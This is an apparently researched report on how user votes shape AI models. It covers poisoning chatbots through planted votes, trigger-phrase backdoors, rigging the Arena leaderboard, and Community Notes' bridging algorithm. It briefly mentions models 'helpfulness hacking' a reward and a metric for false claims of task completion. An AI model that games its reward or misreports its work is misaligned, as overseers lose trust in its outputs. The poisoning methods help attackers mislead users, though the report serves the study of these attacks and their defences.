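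The false facts rarely appeared in answers to open questions, which are most of what people ask chatbots. With up to 5,000 examples, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge in every combination the researchers tried, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave the false claim in 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often. This result is also more worrying, since a programmer may copy the code without noticing that it skips a security check.

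The effect looks much smaller with direct preference optimisation than with KTO, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring an answer and giving it. Two models trained by direct preference optimisation, with 10% of pairs poisoned, learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, one model did what the attacker wanted 30% of the time and the other 7%, even though the attacker controlled the text.

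A model's style may be easier to shift than the facts it states. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier attack called RankPoison, in which a dishonest annotator made a model's answers noticeably longer by reversing which answers were marked as better.

### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

A large service has far more honest votes than these experiments did. If users voted as often as Meta's users gave hearts, a chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day would collect 100,000 votes daily. An attacker would have to add about 11,000 votes a day to make up 10% of the total, but could cast 200 votes in an afternoon if that were enough in all.

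Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest this is because the malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them.

Research on other stages of training suggests the same thing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase, but 100 were not. This was true even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.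 When the team fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

But those attackers wrote the documents themselves and chose a phrase that ordinary text wouldn't contradict. By contrast, if someone promotes a false claim about a popular subject such as aspirin, thousands of other people may be voting on accurate answers about it. Far fewer people vote on answers about an obscure village or a minor official, so the absolute number of bad votes probably matters most on subjects like these. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, at least in the case they tested.

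The way a developer uses votes can make an attack harder. Meta trained on a sample of its data, and a developer who keeps one vote in ten at random would keep about 20 of an attacker's 200 votes. Using a reward model may also make an attack harder. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the false text, whereas in reinforcement learning a high score can reinforce a false claim only if the chatbot happens to make it. That is unlikely for a claim about an animal that doesn't exist but quite likely for a common coding shortcut. None of these studies tested that difference.

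A reward model can itself go wrong, though. *SAFER* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the choices used to train small reward models. Reversing choices at random had little effect, but reversing carefully selected ones made the models much worse at judging safety while leaving their judgement of ordinary chat mostly intact. The researchers selected these from the whole dataset using a tool that analyses the inside of a reward model, which an outsider with a thumbs-up button can't do.

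Hillel and colleagues report no real case of this attack and did not test a commercial system, which may have filters they couldn't examine. They contacted major providers about the weakness. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish their voting records and a planted claim on an obscure subject could remain in a model for a long time before anyone asked about it.

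### Malicious votes over many rounds

An attacker who keeps voting can also affect the long-run result of repeated retraining. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that hires people to vote on a rival's system to make it less appealing. They extend the formula for repeated picks so that a fixed share of picks comes from malicious users, who have their own scores for each output.

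The outcome depends partly on the *covariance* between attackers' and honest users' scores (strictly, between e raised to each score). The covariance is positive if attackers tend to favour outputs that honest users like, and negative if they tend to favour outputs that honest users dislike. When it is positive or zero, honest users' average reward keeps rising despite the attack. Someone who votes at random has a covariance of zero, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. When the covariance is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee improvement, and the average may fall or swing back and forth.

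A negative covariance doesn't make failure certain, because honest votes still pull the other way. Suppose there are only two answers, attackers choose the wrong one 98% of the time, and users pick from many outputs. Solving Wei and Zhang's formula for this case gives the wrong answer's eventual share:

| Malicious share of votes | Honest users choose the accurate answer 62% of the time | Honest users choose it 88% of the time |
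|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 4% |
| 10% | 24% | 10% |
| 20% | 49% | 22% |
| 40% | 100% | 45% |

Attackers gain most where honest users barely care which answer wins or can't easily tell the answers apart, because those users' votes largely cancel out. Attackers also have to keep voting until the accurate answer has disappeared, or honest users' votes will bring it back.

Wei and Zhang tested the idea with an image generator, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and simulated users who liked aeroplanes most. When an attacker reversed the 20% of choices whose reversal would do the most damage, the generator came to produce mainly the classes that users liked least. Random reversals did less harm, and the generator still made a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes, though results varied considerably between runs. Adding real photographs to the training data pulled the output toward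 their mix of classes, but not toward what users wanted.

Casting 20 per cent of the votes would take a lot of people on a service with millions of voters, but Botto has so few weekly voters that 25 to 50 determined newcomers would be enough if everyone's votes counted equally. The attack also assumes that the rival knows what honest users like. Wei and Zhang suppose it learns this from its own customers.

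### BlenderBot 3

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a public test of learning from users who might be hostile. In August 2022, Meta opened a chatbot with 175 billion parameters to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, they could say whether the message was off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam-like, or bad in some other way. The team planned to filter the feedback, then retrain the model in large batches instead of updating it live.

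Shuster and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. In 2016, Twitter users got Tay to post offensive content, but they did it by sending it messages, not by voting.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that BlenderBot 3 collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part they analysed, users voted on about one reply in 25, far more often than Meta AI's users give hearts. The researchers classed about 30% of participants as adversarial because a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations. They admit this cut-off is fairly arbitrary. The share also depended on publicity. A small test before the launch attracted far fewer hostile users than the weeks after the launch, when press coverage and social media posts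 brought people who wanted to talk about Facebook and its chief executive.

People who are rude to a chatbot can still vote honestly on its replies. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, to judge a sample of the replies. In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked and 84.8% of those without a vote. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A thumbs up from the adversarial group was therefore still informative, though less so, and the researchers concluded that much of this group's feedback was genuine.

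Honest people also disagreed often. The crowdworkers approved of 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. This makes it hard to identify a troll (an unhelpful or malicious user) from a few odd votes.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed methods for learning from users when some of them give false feedback. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Helpers labelled everything correctly, while ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on the labels had an error rate of 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

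The best method tested against ordinary trolls gives each user a trust score. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and checks how often each user's labels in the remaining part disagree with the model's predictions. It removes users who disagree too often, then removes individual suspicious labels from the remaining users. This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Judging each label without regard to who gave it cut the rate only to 19%, and using perfect knowledge to remove every wrong label cut it to 8%.

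None of the methods reduced the harm from what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% with these trolls, and the method that worked best against ordinary trolls raised it to 28%. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so there was nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. An attacker who promotes false claims about a subject nobody else votes on would have a similar advantage.

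Filtering users in this way helped only slightly on BlenderBot 3's real votes. A reward model trained on 94,428 raw votes matched crowdworkers' verdicts on replies 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised this to 89.2%. The test favoured training on crowdworker judgements because crowdworkers' verdicts were the standard, but the results suggest that a careful judgement is much more useful for training than a filtered vote.

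The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, was better. In a test on 213 conversations, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Thumbs up from users rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies, while thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Users marked slightly more replies as nonsensical or repetitive, though few replies got either label. The gains can't be credited to votes alone, because the reward model also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets.

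Rewarding good replies didn't make the chatbot safe with hostile users. In the most adversarial conversations, a smaller version's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after this training. The team needed separate safety training, with examples of when to change the subject and when not to, to raise the share above 99%.

### What the defences cost honest users

A developer can limit how many votes each person contributes to a training batch. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to deliver 200 votes. The limit is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to decide whose votes are honest, but it does little against someone who can open accounts easily. It also hurts small groups that depend on a few active voters. If 30 speakers of a minority language give 50 votes each, the limit cuts their contribution from 1,500 votes to 150, while a million people who vote once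 each keep all their votes.

Trust scores are more precise against one persistent troll, but they measure agreement with a model that learned mostly from the majority. If a developer removed everyone whose votes disagreed with the model's predictions more than 30% of the time, a group that sincerely disagreed on 40% of questions would vanish from the data. Wei and Zhang warn about this effect in filters that remove unusual votes. They designed their attack to look normal to such filters, so honest dissenters could be easier to catch than attackers.

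The trust-score method that did best against ordinary trolls also removed some correct labels, which raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when all the simulated users were helpers. A gentler version, which weighs each label's own score against the user's record, kept the error rate at 4% in that case, but had a 15% error rate instead of 12% when half the users were trolls. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues also dropped good replies from the conversations of users who had sent unsafe messages. This precaution is sensible, but a classifier could also flag someone describing abuse they had suffered, and the chatbot would then learn less from conversations like theirs.

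A developer can address the weakness of per-person limits by searching for groups of accounts that opened together, ask nearly identical questions and vote the same way within a short time. But honest users sometimes behave this way too. If a patients' group discovers that a chatbot gives wrong advice about a rare disease, its members may all ask about it on the same evening and vote the answer down. An automatic filter would discard these votes, which could have corrected the mistake. A human reviewer could tell the difference, but review takes time, and a developer who updates as often as Cursor has little of it.

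Checking facts before training is the most direct defence against planted falsehoods, because it works no matter who voted or how many accounts they had. A developer could compare each well-rated answer with reliable sources and scan program code for known security holes. This would probably stop the invented animals and false headlines in the MIT experiments. But it works worst on subjects with few written sources, such as local customs, small languages and very recent events. If the checker rejects whatever it can't confirm, it will discard correct votes from people who know these subjects. Sending unconfirmed claims to someone with the relevant knowledge would avoid much of that loss, but paying for the review would cost far more per answer than collecting a click.

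## Can public leaderboards be rigged, and do they steer developers?

Votes can also shape a model whose developer never trains on thumbs-up ratings. On Arena, a public website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by these votes. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to build their next model to rank well. People then vote on that model's answers. Each round of this loop usually takes weeks or months, compared with hours for Cursor's loop.

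### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena's *How It Works* explains that visitors write their own prompts and see the models' names only after voting. Votes cast with the names visible don't count. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported more than 1.5 million votes in 2024, and the text leaderboard alone now has over 5 million.

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes and converts the scores to a scale like the one chess players use. A model 400 points ahead of another wins ten times as often as it loses. With a 100-point lead it wins 64% of the time, and with a 10-point lead it wins 51.4% of the time. Many models are within a few points of each other, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places.

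Arena keeps adjusting how it calculates the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 it has given less weight to common kinds of battle so that heavily shown models don't dominate the result. In May 2026 it began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each bias, much as style control does for length. It has also published its scoring code, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains, and it releases some of the votes, so outsiders can check part of the ranking.

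### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, enough for second place. But people who tried Maverick elsewhere found that it performed quite differently, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

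Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

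Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the model's uneven quality on services that were still setting it up. Setup problems may explain some of the early complaints, but not why Meta advertised the score of a different model.

This required no dishonest votes. Visitors apparently preferred the experimental version's answers, and the ranking misled people because few of them could use the model that had earned it. Style control, which accounts for length and formatting, wouldn't have solved the problem, since it moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. The rest of its lead must have come from other qualities, perhaps a warmer tone or better conversation. The drop to 32nd also sounds worse than it was, since The Decoder notes that the score differences were often marginal and that some older models ranked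 above the popular Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Arena promised to tighten its rules, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available. A developer can preview a model publicly on Arena shortly before release, but must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model.

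### Votes in bad faith

Arena hides the models' names so people can't just vote for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this protection weak because they could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. They then simulated an attacker in an offline copy of Arena built on about 1.7 million real votes.

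| Move in the ranking | Malicious votes | Battles the attacker takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

About a thousand votes could therefore change the order at the top of the leaderboard. The attacker needs far more battles than votes because the chosen model appears in fewer than 2% of battles, and the simulated attacker doesn't vote in the rest. Arena could look for this pattern of skipped votes to detect an attack.

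The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site, and some detection of malicious users. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers, who began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop bots. Two of the researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, had also written the paper that introduced Arena. At the time, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though a successful attempt could have gone unnoticed.

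In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and strengthened its filter for conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its identity. That September it began discarding votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, a similar filter caught attackers who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but missed those whose other votes looked ordinary. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made such attackers easier to catch, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

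### Rigging without fake votes

A person can also change a model's rank without voting against their own opinion. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on just over 100,000 real votes released by Arena, covering 55 models. They expected these manipulations to work because a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, in which the presence of a third option can determine which of two others ranks higher.

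| Manipulation | Most the researchers added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Added models | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Added models and chosen prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Strategic voting includes votes on pairs that don't contain the favoured model, since that model also gains when its close rivals lose. Adding new models to the leaderboard helps the favoured model if it beats them more reliably than its rivals do. Choosing prompts from an area where the favoured model is strong can also raise its rank, even if every vote is sincere. For example, battles in Hungarian lifted Reka Core from 33rd to 18th.

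The 45-place jump is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined added models with chosen prompts, and adding models alone usually raised the favourite by one to seven places. Small moves were much easier, with a rise of two or three places often taking less than 2% of the votes, or under 2,000.

The effort needed to rig a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes. On the live text leaderboard, 2% would be about 100,000 votes. The earlier study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed only a few hundred, but it counted only votes on the favoured model. If every battle the attacker took part in is counted, moving the second and fifth models by one place took about 1% to 3% of the total, a similar share. Rigging the text leaderboard would therefore be a large operation and hard to hide. Arena's code and search leaderboards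 are more vulnerable because they are closer in size to the data that Fleisig and colleagues used.

The easiest models to move up the rankings tended to sit just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. A jump of ten places there could help a developer advertise its model, even though the difference in quality may be too small for any user to notice.

For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try any of this on the live site. Their main voting results also assume that the manipulator knows which models are answering, and in their own tests, identifying commercial models was much harder than identifying open ones.

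Their results also cast doubt on leaderboards that nobody is rigging. Including or excluding one company's family of models could shift other models by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of random battles also changed the rankings, so some of the shift was chance, but for some families it was bigger than chance could produce.

One remedy is based on Nauru's version of the Borda count, in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The order in which a voter ranks the weakest candidates therefore hardly matters. Researchers documented voters and candidates exploiting the ordinary Borda count in Kiribati, which has used it in some elections, but the same tricks seem to work far less well in Nauru. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule to the Bradley-Terry model, the biggest gain from added models fell from 15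 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

They also suggest verified accounts, a limit on how many battles people can view without voting, and equal weight for each group of similar prompts. Equal weights would keep a surge of Hungarian questions from skewing the overall ranking. But they would also give a few hundred honest Hungarian votes as much influence as a million English ones, which could make a small group of prompts an easy target for manipulation.

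### Testing in private

Honest votes on ordinary prompts can produce a misleading ranking if companies see their scores before deciding which to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles from Arena, covering 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that developers could enter several unreleased models under codenames and publish the score of only the one they chose to release. Meta had 27 such models on the main arena shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had ten.

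Some of the benefit of entering several models is luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and chance typically shifts each score by 10 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 15 points too high. If the ten models also differ in how much voters like them, typically by 30 points, the winner will appear about 49 points better than the average entry, and about 44 of those points will be real. New votes after the release gradually remove the part due to luck, but the real advantage with voters remains.

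Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to the live site, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the margins of error were about 20 points and overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard its lower score benefits from this kind of noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

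The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

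Arena is probably right that luck adds little in the long run. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters, so a developer who picks the most popular of 27 variants is tuning to their taste even if it never trains on their votes. The public would also learn something from the unpublished scores. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address this, since a company that can quietly drop its lower scores has an incentive to keep entering models until one does well.

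### Who gets the data

Companies that run their own models on Arena also receive the prompts people send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The figures for open models differ mostly because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding the two groups gives 38.6%.

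To test whether such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different data mixtures and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A language model judged the answers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
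| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result is not evidence about the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is for models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps models with Arena's kind of question, but not that it would double their win rate with real voters.

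Arena has argued that developers can't prepare for its questions because around 70% of each month's prompts are new, but that leaves about 30% that aren't. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. A model can also get better at a type of question without having seen the exact wording.

The researchers made five recommendations, and Arena has acted on some of them:

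| Recommendation | Arena's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Still shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Allows several, with no published number |
| Retire open and commercial models at equal rates | No such rule in its policy |
| Choose models for battles more fairly | Usually shows public models equally often, with exceptions, and reweights the votes |
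| List every retired model | Keeps a public list |

Retired models matter because their scores rest on old battles, while the questions keep changing. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing on Arena, which had officially retired 47 at the time of their study. Reweighting can't supply the missing votes on newer questions.

In September 2025, Arena also began labeling a model's score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Waiting for new votes corrects well for lucky scores, but it doesn't help when a company selected a model for its appeal to voters, because the new votes come from the same kind of people.

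### Do developers still tune to these votes?

Developers still take part. In September 2026, Arena's text leaderboard gained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants, and Arena gives them the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence which models move forward. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers, so it has a commercial reason to say that votes matter and to keep the companies it ranks happy.

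It is unclear how much the votes count inside those companies. LMArena has said that developers differ in how they use and value human preferences. The clearest public case of a model tailored to voters is still Llama 4, from April 2025. By contrast, OpenAI's concise GPT-5.3 does poorly in the raw ranking of the French arena Compar:IA, which is some evidence that it was not built to win such votes, though this is only one model on one site.

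To settle the question, researchers would need the private scores of all the variants a company tested and a record of which one it released. If companies nearly always released the top scorer, even when other variants did better on other tests, votes would be steering the releases. Only Arena and the developers have those records.

Arena has begun to rank models by more than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, tests models on longer tasks and measures, for example, whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. The Alignment Index, added in October, tracks unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Bold text can't raise a model's score on these measures, but they can have other flaws. Until 30 September, the Agent Arena's "steerability" score gave credit only when a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model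 that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none.

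## Does requiring agreement between opposed groups help?

Arena counts votes for a model the same way whether or not the people who cast them usually agree with one another. *Bridging* counts an output as good only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. The best-known example is Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch.

On X, volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and it publishes both the algorithm and the ratings. According to Poynter (2022), the aim was to add useful context rather than rule on facts, and the design included a mechanism against partisan brigading. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater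 Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta and TikTok have since adopted the same core algorithm.

### How a note gets its score

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method. A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

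The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The product of the two viewpoint factors raises the expected rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note term is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings together. It works out viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without any data on the raters' politics. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the result still matches politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

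The basic rule is to publish a note if its note term is above 0.4 and its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of 1, judge two notes. Assume also that all the raters are equally generous and that the overall mean is 0.17, about what the algorithm finds in X's real data.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Total approval | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
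|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.58 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the votes. Note A has the higher approval, but X would publish only Note B. If another 1,000 left-leaning raters found Note A helpful, its approval would rise to 98%, but its note term would stay at 0.33.

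The real algorithm also penalises large values when it fits the formula, and the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint factors. When viewpoint can explain a set of ratings, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint rather than to the note's quality. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, so a good note can remain unpublished because too few people have rated it.

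### A proposal to train on bridged votes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people, with only people rating the notes. It also suggested using the ratings to train the models, which it called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. Three of the nine researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

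A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. Software would combine these predictions to estimate the draft's note term, which training would use as the reward. In the example above, this reward would be higher for Note B, whereas a reward model fitted to the pooled votes would score Note A higher. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training a model to predict which research will attract more citations, but its method doesn't require opposed groups to agree.

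Li and colleagues name four risks. A model trained for high helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". This would be harder to notice than a chatbot's needless goodbyes. Human writers might lose interest if machines wrote most of the notes. The models might settle on one bland, inoffensive style. They could also produce more notes than people have time to rate.

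To counter blandness, the researchers suggest rewarding drafts that try a new style or line of research, as well as those with high predicted scores. They also suggest having two AI systems argue for and against a note before people rate it, and reusing approved notes on similar posts to save raters' time. The paper is a proposal and reports no training results, so it is not yet known whether a model would exploit the predicted note term.

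### AI-written notes on trial

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and 18.0% of their notes reached helpful status, versus 8.9% of human-written notes. The AI share of notes seems to have grown quickly. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 article by Alexios Mantzarlis headlined "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes", though the two counts may not be directly comparable.

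Comparing success rates is also misleading, because people and AI writers write about different posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer used one model to search the web and X for evidence, and another to decide whether a note was worth writing and to draft it.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
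|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Achieved helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Classed as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

On these posts, human notes achieved helpful status more often than AI notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

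To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes, but the difference in how many reached helpful status was small enough to be chance. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time. The AI writer was about as good as the human volunteers, or a little better.

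On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker's main formula implies that raters far to the right preferred the human notes, although such a formula is least reliable at the extremes. This qualifies their conclusion that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. A model trained only on average ratings could gain a good deal by pleasing the left and centre, and bridging is meant to discount that kind of gain.

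Raters praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral language. These notes were also longer, averaging 36 words compared with 27, and had more links. Length and links attracted votes in Search Arena too. But style probably wasn't the only reason for the praise, because among the sources for which Li and Bakker could find ratings, the AI's were rated higher for factual reporting.

Raters who found fault with a note called it unnecessary 36.6% of the time if an AI wrote it and 25.7% if a person did. The AI writer often tried to correct jokes, satire and personal opinions. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. The study didn't independently check the notes' accuracy, so it can't show whether the AI made fewer mistakes or the raters missed more of them.

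### Notes that change with the votes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok writes the first draft of a note. Contributors with a strong record of writing notes can request a draft, and others rate it and suggest changes. Grok decides whether the suggestions justify a new version. It readily replaces a version that raters found unhelpful, but changes one with helpful status only for a strong reason. If nothing changes for two weeks, the note's status becomes final.

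Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, as calling this "continuous learning from community feedback". The documented learning consists of revisions to a note's text. X hasn't shown that it also retrains Grok on the ratings. If it doesn't, correcting a note about one flood improves that note but doesn't make the model better at writing about the next flood.

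De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied the first three months, using data on 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. They used one language model to sort the suggestions and another to judge which ones appeared in the next version.

About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note at all, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised sources and 31.3% of those about editing, but only 1.2% of those that expressed moral or personal opinions. De and colleagues also list factual corrections and added context among the suggestions most likely to succeed. Grok adopted 4% of the suggestions from contributors who objected to using AI in Community Notes. Ignoring unsupported opinions may improve the notes, but it means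 that a model owned by the platform's operator determines which users' objections affect them.

Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, though scores often fell from one version to the next. Notes with seven or more versions improved the most. Some of this improvement may not be real. A draft may get a low score partly because its first few raters were unusually strict. If that score prompts a revision, the next version would probably score higher even if Grok had barely changed the text. Drafts with the lowest scores tended to gain the most, which is consistent with both this explanation and a real improvement. X could distinguish between the two by randomly assigning raters to see either the old version or the new one.

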